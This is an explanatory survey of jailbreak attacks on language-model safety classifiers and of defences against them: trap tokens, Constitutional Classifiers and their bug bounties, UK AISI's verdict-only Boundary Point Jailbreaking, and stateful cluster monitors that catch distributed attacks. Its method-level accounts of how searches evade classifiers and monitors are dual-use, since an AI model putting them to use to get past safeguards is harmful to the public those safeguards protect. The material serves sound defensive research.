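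When an attack succeeds despite Snare, the trap tokens left in the prompt can still reveal it. Across five suffix attacks on three open models, 8.27% of attempts produced a jailbreak with Snare, compared with 53% with no defence. Snare's detector flagged 109 of the 124 successful prompts, so blocking flagged prompts would cut the success rate to 1%. The detector rarely flagged harmless texts on two of the models, but it flagged about 5% of them on Vicuna.

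Du and colleagues tested Snare against three adaptive attackers. One had the full list of trap tokens and excluded them, another had a penalty for using them, and a third had the full list and ran for up to 4,000 rounds instead of 500. All three failed completely. However, each was a version of GCG attacking one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and GCG had succeeded on only 28% of requests to that model without Snare. The random search would have been a harder test because it had succeeded on 94%. It did poorly against Snare in its ordinary form, but Du and colleagues didn't adapt it to avoid the traps.

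A defence can ruin one source of the attacker's feedback without fixing the underlying weakness. Researchers who study image classifiers call a common form of this obfuscated gradients, where the attack fails because the gradient has become useless, but another kind of search still succeeds. Snare's traps rely on more than the gradient, but they work mainly through the attacker's loss, which PAIR never uses. Snare reduced PAIR's success rate only from 14% to 10% on Qwen, but from 15% to zero on Llama 3.

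A more demanding self-test comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, who studied detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activations. They gave the attacker full access and designed a separate attack for each detector by adding an evasion term to GCG's loss:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{jailbreak}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{evasion}}$$

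The second term measures how suspicious the prompt looks to the detector, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. Four existing detectors caught none of these attacks on Vicuna and at most 28% on Llama 2.

The researchers' own detector caught 85% and 76%, with false alarms on about 5% of harmless prompts. At each layer of the model, it ranks a set of reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. A jailbreak's activations tend to move towards those of the harmless prompts as the model processes it, so these ranks change in an unusual way. Ranks have no useful gradient, so the attack had to optimise an approximation. Part of the detector's advantage may therefore come from being hard to attack with GCG, which would not hinder a search that worked directly from the detector's verdicts.

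## Deployed safety classifiers tested with one bit of feedback (2025 to 2026)

An attacker who sees only a classifier's verdict gets one bit of feedback per query. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Nasr and colleagues didn't test, put attackers in roughly this position, because a user whose message they block learns little else. People spent thousands of hours attacking these classifiers by hand. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published an automated attack that needed only the verdicts.

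### How the classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. The constitution is a list of plain-language rules on which content to allow and which to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A model with no safety training writes questions and answers for every category, and software creates more examples by translating these, rewording them and adding known jailbreak styles. The developers train two classifiers on all these examples and a pool of harmless text. To cover a new danger, they change the rules and generate new data.

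The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier scores the reply while the chatbot is still writing it, and the system cuts the reply off if the score passes a threshold. This means that the classifier has to judge a reply before it is complete. Its training loss is

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \text{BCE}(y, p_k)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, $p_k$ is the classifier's estimate of $y$ after $k$ tokens, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a standard penalty for confident wrong estimates. The first term keeps the classifier in practice at predicting text. If the tea shop used such a classifier to stop poems, the score might be low after "Steam curls", rise at the first rhyme and end the reply halfway through the third line.

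### A private bounty and a public challenge

Anthropic held two contests. The first was a private bug bounty with 405 invited participants, about 183 of whom were active. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from an unprotected model. The top reward was $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a lower estimate of just over 3,000.

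Nobody got all ten answers with one jailbreak. Participants got more than six in nine of the 113 reports, often by exploiting the grading with very long replies or harmless-sounding versions of the questions. When the researchers replayed a tenth of the contest's prompts, 14% worked on a model with safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers.

However, the system in this contest was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. A later version used a smaller model and covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but those attacks were not adapted to it. The improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic when its rules covered the wider range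 of weapons.

The second contest was open to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions, all about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered another's jailbreak borderline universal.

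The public challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, something a person without expertise couldn't easily judge. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally update them after seeing an attack. Even so, one success in 3,700 hours suggests that finding a universal jailbreak by hand had become hard but not impossible.

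### The successor

The first design judged the message and the reply separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this by scattering a request among harmless material, or by getting the model to reply in terms that made sense only when read with the message. These attacks also make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of hard science questions correctly in normal use, but 32% and 49% under two of the attacks.

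Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the message. It took 50% more computing than the old pair, so they looked for a cheap way to screen traffic first. The final version uses a linear probe, which calculates a score from the activations the chatbot has already computed:

$$p_k = \sigma(w \cdot a_k + b)$$

Here $a_k$ is the list of activations at token $k$, $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. In training, the developers average the scores over 16 tokens before applying $\sigma$, so that one odd word won't trigger an alarm. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier, and the system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

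The table compares four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
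| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Anthropic says the final version adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model. It also reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% for the original system in 2025 to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when compared with the first design as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it, and the savings in computing are the clearest improvement.

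The evidence on robustness is weaker. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. But if it were as vulnerable as the first design, testers would expect to find 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The bounty on the third design also ended without a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that design, with considerable effort and automated tools, so such jailbreaks could exist for the final version too.

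### Why one bit seemed too little

Automatic searches were less successful than people against such classifiers, partly because of the lack of feedback. Suppose the tea shop's filter reliably blocks requests for poems, and a customer tries 20 versions of a note meant to get one through. The filter blocks them all, so the customer has no reason to prefer any of them, and a small change to any version will almost certainly be blocked too.

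A yes-or-no answer is worth a full bit only if both answers are equally likely. If a query gets through with probability $p$, the answer carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. When one query in a million gets through, this is about 0.00002 bits, and Kaneko and Baldwin's bound on queries grows as the information in each one shrinks.

The Boundary Attack on image classifiers also used only the model's decisions, but it had an easier task because the attacker could measure the remaining distance to the original picture without sending a query. A jailbreak search that starts from a blocked request has no such measure of progress.

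### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

UK AISI's attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), produces a text that an attacker can put in front of a harmful question to get it past a classifier. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that uses no proxy model, no scores and no existing jailbreak of the classifier. The search works on easier cases before the real one so that progress can be measured.

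They ran it in November 2025 against the classifiers that screen Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 for biological misuse. They then tried the resulting texts on questions the search had not used, and graded the answers with a rubric that checks for specific technical details.

| | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost | $330 | $210 |
| Average score before | 0% | 0% |
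| Average score after | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best of 50 attempts per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average with basic extra prompting | 68% | not given |
| Best of 50 with extra prompting | 80.4% | not given |

The averages leave out attempts that returned no text, so an attacker would do worse over all attempts. The two companies' results come from different sets of questions, so they don't show whose classifier is stronger. But both texts were universal jailbreaks. Anthropic confirmed that BPJ would have met its bug bounty's standard, and that the company knew of no earlier fully automatic attack that had succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers with this level of access.

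Each query costs very little, about a twentieth of a cent or less. However, the search against Anthropic's classifiers took more than twice as many queries as there were chats in the whole public challenge, and more than twice the number of loss evaluations in a standard GCG run. Showing the attacker only the verdict evidently didn't prevent a search, but it meant the search needed a very large number of attempts.

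An ordinary customer would have had difficulty making those attempts. The researchers used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and according to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. The experiments therefore measure how well the classifiers resist a search without the usual account controls. An attacker would need to avoid those controls only during the search, since the finished text is universal.

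BPJ also attacks only the classifier. To stop the chatbot itself from refusing, Davies and colleagues added a simple jailbreak that a person had found. They consider such jailbreaks much easier to find than a way past the classifiers, but using one meant that the full attack wasn't automatic. They didn't test classifiers whose verdicts vary a lot at random, and that randomness might make the search harder.

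Using BPJ also requires skill. It took months to develop, and the published account leaves out some details of the algorithm, the code and the attack texts used on the commercial systems. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help from UK AISI. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers, who might not be able to reproduce BPJ. That protection will weaken if someone releases a working program, or if AI models become able to write one.

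UK AISI told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication. Both reproduced it and developed measures specifically against it, which they were still testing with UK AISI at publication. UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many queries.

The attack on Claude is dated 27 November 2025. Cunningham and colleagues began a trial of their final design on Sonnet 4.5 traffic on 1 December, so BPJ probably defeated an earlier version. It's unclear how the final design would have fared. Its probe reads the chatbot's activations, which Anthropic thinks are harder to manipulate than the chatbot's output, but BPJ requires no knowledge of how a classifier makes its decisions.

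### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) shows how much safeguards differ between companies, though it leaves out attacks like BPJ. For FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, the researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer. The requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

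| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 by the expert | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

For Grok 4.5, a universal jailbreak in the cyber area alone cost about $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The $14,000 figures are statistical lower bounds. For example, if 0.3% of the combinations had worked on Claude Fable 5, a random thousand would have included at least one that worked 95% of the time, so the true share is probably lower and might be zero. In a check against human labels, the automatic grader missed about 24% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures, so the study is more likely to have undercounted jailbreaks than overcounted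 them.

All these attacks were prepared in advance. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that repeatedly adapt an attack to the target's responses, including GCG and BPJ, because running them for every model and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. As with any fixed list of attacks, the failures of Grok and Gemini are more informative than the zeros for the other two. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* has since reported a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

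The differences between companies probably reflect their investment in safeguards more than their models' capabilities. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's testing, Xander Davies reported that capability scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. For some models, the time needed to find a jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, although the testers had still jailbroken every model.

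### Safeguard tests in recent system cards

Anthropic explains in the system card for Fable 5, the report that accompanied the model, that when its classifiers detect cyber use, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users can always see the switch. This helps people whose harmless requests set off the classifier, but it also gives attackers a clear one-bit signal of whether a request was flagged. Anthropic had planned to keep its safeguard against helping to develop frontier AI models invisible, but reversed the decision within 48 hours because of complaints.

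An external bug bounty on Fable 5 ran for more than 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak, according to XOOMAR, a writer on the site DEV Community. Narrower jailbreaks can still matter. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for everyone. Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the government had described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which involved asking the model to fix software flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, considered this ordinary defensive work. If she is right, a classifier strict enough to stop it would also block people trying to make their software safer.

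Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the later Fable 5.1. It chose a wide safety margin for the model's cyber classifiers, which still block some harmless uses. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits the improvement to new ways of training the model itself, so separate classifiers might stop some of the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI replayed old attacks for part of the tests and also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest internal attackers. Neither company says how many queries an adaptive search like BPJ would need against these models. Both companies have since released newer versions.

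OpenAI has also made its safeguards better at using context from other conversations, and GPT-6 Astra refuses more readily when an account seems high-risk. An attacker who sends hundreds of thousands of queries might therefore face a stricter system as the search goes on.

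## Detecting the search from its queries (2019 to 2026)

A search for a jailbreak usually sends the target many related inputs, so a provider that records them may recognise the search before it succeeds. Researchers call a defence stateful if it judges a query together with earlier ones, and stateless if it judges each query alone. Suppose a customer asks the tea shop's chatbot for a poem in 40 slightly different ways. A stateless filter treats the fortieth message like the first, while a person reading the log would have noticed the pattern after three or four.

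When PubDef's developers left query-based attacks out of their design, they relied on defences of this kind, which had first been proposed four years earlier.

### Similar pictures from one account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting attacks on image classifiers from the attacker's queries. An attack such as the Boundary Attack sends thousands of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do.

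Chen and colleagues' defence keeps a record of each account's queries. A neural network turns every picture into 256 numbers, and pictures that look alike get similar numbers even if one is rotated or brightened. For each new picture, the defence finds the 50 most similar ones from the same account and averages their distances from it. If the average falls below a threshold, the provider cancels the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

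The defence doesn't make the classifier any harder to fool. The Boundary Attack still succeeded every time, but it took an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms. That is one alarm every 51 queries, the fastest rate possible for a defence that needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison. An attacker would have to open nearly 300 accounts to produce one adversarial example.

Chen and colleagues then tried attacks that disguise each picture before sending it. The best of these succeeded 76% of the time and needed 97 accounts. Even an attacker who knew which queries would trigger detection would have to wait for old queries to expire if they used a single account. If the provider kept queries for 100 hours, making one adversarial example would take more than a year. Storing the queries would cost the provider at most 14 cents per user per month.

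A transfer attack sends only the finished picture, so this defence can't detect it. The researchers therefore combined it with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked pictures made with other models, much as PubDef did later. This cut the error rate under one transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%. The Boundary Attack still succeeded 95% of the time against the retrained classifier and needed only about a third more queries. As in the PubDef experiments, training against transfer attacks gave little protection against a search on the target, so that protection came mainly from the detector.

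### One record for all accounts

Counting accounts helps only if accounts are hard to get. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020; final version 2022) assumes that an attacker who loses one account carries on from another, so its defence compares each picture with those from all users.

Doing this directly would be far too slow, since comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others took 23 minutes. Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead:

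1. It rounds the colour values, so that very small changes disappear.
2. It puts the values in a single row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 runs.
3. It applies a one-way hash to each run. This is a function that produces a random-looking number and that nobody can practically reverse.
4. It keeps the top 50 numbers as the fingerprint.

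If an attacker changes one colour value, only the 20 runs that contain it change. The fingerprints of the old and new pictures will usually share at least 49 of their 50 numbers, while those of two unrelated pictures share very few. Blacklight flags a picture if its fingerprint overlaps too much with any stored one.

Blacklight rejects flagged queries but leaves the account open, so a false alarm blocks only one of an innocent user's queries, and an attacker gains nothing by switching accounts. In tests with five attacks, it usually detected the attack within two to six queries, although the Boundary Attack took longer to detect. None of the attacks succeeded. Against the earlier defence by Chen and colleagues, attackers who kept going after each detection had succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

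Li and colleagues also tested Blacklight against countermeasures, including simulated attacks far more efficient than any real one, and it held up well. But *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 OARS, an attack by Feng and colleagues, adapted to the detectors and defeated both defences. Both teams of defenders had tried adaptive attacks of their own, so these failures are a stronger warning than the failure of a defence tested only against a fixed list of attacks.

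*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes detection failures partly to comparing a new query with one earlier query at a time. It also lists false alarms as a weakness, because harmless queries can look alike. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are nearly identical even when there is no attack.

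### What is harder with text

An attacker who wants an altered picture to look unchanged has to stay close to the original, so the queries resemble each other. A jailbreak prompt has no original to stay close to, so its wording can vary much more between queries. For example, "Write a poem about tea" and "compose some verses on oolong" mean much the same thing but share no words. A defence for text therefore has to compare meanings, which is harder than comparing colour values.

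Harmless messages also resemble each other much more often than harmless pictures do. Dozens of the tea shop's customers may ask on a Saturday whether it opens on Sunday. A rule that rejected similar queries would let the first customer's question through and block the rest. The defence therefore has to both group similar messages and determine whether each group is harmful.

The attacker can also spread the messages over many accounts, as with image queries. To detect this, the defender has to keep a record of all users' messages, which may include medical questions, legal documents and company secrets.

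### Clustering requests and judging the clusters

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, May 2026) describes a monitor that partly addresses all three problems. The monitor is designed to catch cyberattacks that someone has split into small tasks and given to AI agents under separate accounts. Each task looks like ordinary programming, so a monitor that reads one conversation at a time has little evidence of an attack. At a low false alarm rate, such a monitor caught only 20% of these split attacks, but nearly all attacks that used several steps within one conversation.

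The new monitor handles each request in four steps:

1. A language model rates the request, together with its conversation, from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The program compares this vector with the centre of every existing cluster and finds the closest. If the two are similar enough, the request joins that cluster and the centre shifts slightly towards it. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster.
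4. If the request looks suspicious, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious requests from other sessions, a second model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones. It then allows or refuses the new request.

Write $e$ for the request's vector and $c_1, c_2, \dots$ for the centres of the clusters. The third step chooses

$$j^\star = \arg\max_j \langle e, c_j\rangle$$

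and opens a new cluster if $\langle e, c_{j^\star}\rangle$ is below a threshold.

Suppose the tea shop has one cluster of questions about opening hours and another of requests for poems, and the threshold is 0.6. A customer writes, "Could I have four lines on oolong that rhyme?" The message's similarity is 0.2 to the first cluster and 0.8 to the second, so it joins the poems. A question about parking scores 0.4 and 0.1, both below the threshold, so it starts a new cluster. Later, someone asks the chatbot to finish a sentence that begins "Steam curls above the". This could come from a person writing a label for a new blend, but alongside a dozen requests for verses it looks more like another attempt to get a poem.

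Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less work than comparing it with every stored conversation. If a million conversations form 2,000 clusters, the program makes 2,000 comparisons instead of a million. The second model took longer, but it ran on only a small share of requests, so about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated traffic, hiding 50 split attacks among recorded coding and web sessions. They used either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one and repeated the test five times with different harmless traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The standard monitor in the table uses the same language model but reads only one conversation at a time.

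| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor also caught attacks sooner. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, its slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for a standard monitor that caught fewer attacks overall.

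The improvement is moderate, and the false alarm rates are high for a commercial product. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1.47% interrupts 400 harmless conversations. A real provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments, and made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. They found that the monitor could split one attack among neighbouring clusters, which delayed the second model's review. It also kept ambiguous requests in the record too long, which caused false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to draw on several related clusters at once and to show the second model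 only the most suspicious requests, without duplicates.

Brown and colleagues were surprised to find that the monitor also helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks. People trying to jailbreak the model reused variations of the same prompt under different user names, so the second model received several versions together. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but more activity within the same conversation made little difference after the first few thousand tokens. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who works hard to disguise the tasks can still get some of them done.

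### Jailbreak searches against a cluster monitor

The November 2026 study by Sabolić and colleagues tested this kind of monitor against automatic jailbreak searches. Three of the researchers, Yarin Gal, Eric Winsor and Xander Davies of UK AISI, had also worked on BPJ, the search that needs only a classifier's verdicts.

The first safeguard was a stateless classifier, GPT-5.6 Luna with written instructions to block or allow each message. The stateful version added a simplified form of the monitor from Brown and colleagues. When a cluster reached five different messages, a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reviewed a sample of them and classified the group as an attack or not. If it was classified as an attack, the system permanently blocked the cluster and every later message that joined it. Otherwise, Terra reviewed the cluster again each time it roughly doubled in size, at 11, 23 and 47 messages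 and so on, which kept the number of reviews small even for very popular topics.

The attackers learned only whether the system had blocked each message, and could use any number of accounts. They tried 35 harmful requests, most of which the researchers had chosen because they were difficult for BPJ. The table gives the share of requests that got through.

| Attack | Queries allowed per request | Stateless classifier | With the cluster monitor |
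|---|---|---|---|
| BPJ | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR, adapted to use verdicts only | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |
| Unrefined first drafts from PAIR's attacker model | 4,800 | 60% | 11% |

The monitor worked because it removed the feedback that the search needed. It blocked BPJ's clusters within a few queries, and every later query got the same answer. Hiding token probabilities had only reduced how much an attacker could learn from each query. BPJ also failed on ten easier requests, so the result doesn't depend on having chosen difficult ones.

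PAIR's 9% is less certain because it depends on how much effort the attacker and defender put in. With better instructions and settings, PAIR succeeded on about 26% of requests, and on 49% with ten times as many queries. The researchers then improved the stateless classifier's instructions, and the stronger version of PAIR succeeded on none of the 15 requests in a test.

The defence also raised the share of harmless messages blocked from 0.35% to 3.5%. When the second model wrongly flags a cluster as harmful, everyone who later asks about the same thing gets a refusal. In their trial, Anthropic's latest Constitutional Classifiers refused only 0.05% of traffic, but they cover a much narrower range of subjects. Real users might see more refusals than the study found, because the researchers had removed borderline messages from the harmless traffic. The researchers expect that better instructions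 for the second model could lower the rate.

Attackers who adapted to the monitor regained success rates of up to 100%. This was likely, given the history of image classifiers, and so the 0% and 9% apply only to attackers who don't know about the monitor or don't respond to it. Sabolić and colleagues still consider stateful defences promising because they stopped the existing searches almost completely.

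The study may make such monitors look weaker than they could be. The researchers tested their own implementation, built from general-purpose models with written instructions, whereas a provider could train models specifically for both jobs. Their monitor received only the text of each message, with no information about who sent it. They didn't test a deployed system or measure the cost of running one. Only one of the 35 requests concerned chemistry or biology, so the results are weak evidence about the areas where companies use their strictest classifiers. The success rates count every request that got past the safeguard, though the chatbot behind it might have refused some.

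### Bans, rate limits and identity checks

Providers also have information about their users that neither monitor used, such as their payment method and how often the system has blocked them. The simplest use of this information is to close accounts that look like part of an attack.

Bans could make a long search much more expensive by forcing the attacker to open many accounts. BPJ's search against Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries, from accounts that the company had exempted from bans. If a provider closed each account after 1,000 queries, the same search would need 660 accounts. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) cites a similar effect in work on copying image classifiers, where a stateful defence called SEAT forced attackers to open up to 65 accounts to copy a single model.

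Short searches are harder to detect from their queries. ReCode averaged about seven calls per request on GPT-5, and a transfer attack may need only one message. A provider that closed accounts after seven suspicious messages would lose many innocent customers.

False alarms limit how strict a ban can be, even with a good detector. If a detector flags 0.1% of harmless queries, a business that sends 10,000 of them would set it off about ten times. Chen and colleagues thought a real service might need a lower false-alarm rate than the 0.1% they had used. They also suggested waiting for a random number of further queries before closing an account, because an attacker who was banned immediately would know which query had caused it.

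Rate limits slow a search without requiring the provider to decide who is an attacker. But limits high enough for large customers still let an attacker search quickly. In 2019, Google's image recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries per minute, a rate at which 660,000 queries would take about six hours. With a limit of 1,000 per day, the same search would take almost two years on one account, but that limit would be too low for many businesses.

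Identity checks make new accounts harder to get. Chen and colleagues assumed that an attacker would need something like a valid phone number or credit card for each account. Providers can also use checks to relax a safeguard for people with a good reason. A footnote in Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a Cyber Verification Program, which organisations can apply to if their security work would otherwise trigger the cyber safeguards on Claude Opus 4.7. Such a program lets a provider keep a classifier strict for everyone else. Verification doesn't help when an attacker has stolen a verified customer's login details.

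### The privacy cost of keeping a record

A provider can recognise a pattern across requests only if it keeps the requests for a while. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that storing users' pictures for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, which was one reason for storing 256 numbers instead of each picture. A fingerprint or a vector may be enough to group messages by topic, but the second model in the text monitors reads the messages themselves.

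Many business customers had agreements under which AI companies kept none of their data. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and began keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives Best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of an attack that becomes visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

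Many customers, especially in regulated industries, objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives privileged legal material and drug-safety reports as examples of information that only certain people may see. A company that lets a supplier store such data may also have to change its contracts and notify its own customers.

In August, OpenAI took advantage of the dispute by announcing that it was testing Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns of misuse across related interactions without keeping customers' data. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined warning signal, without the prompts or responses behind it.

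Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September and opened a public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Automated systems run by Anthropic or the cloud provider search them for patterns across requests. If they find something, they create a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses, and the customer's security team investigates. Employees of Anthropic and the cloud provider can't read the conversations, and neither company uses them to train models.

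The customer pays for the storage, but the bigger change is that the customer also responds to warnings. This works well when a bank's employee is misusing the model or someone has stolen the bank's login details, because the bank also wants to stop the misuse. It would work less well if the customer were running the search itself. Anthropic restricts the system to eligible organisations, which should make this less likely. The 30-day rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use Anthropic's most capable models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.
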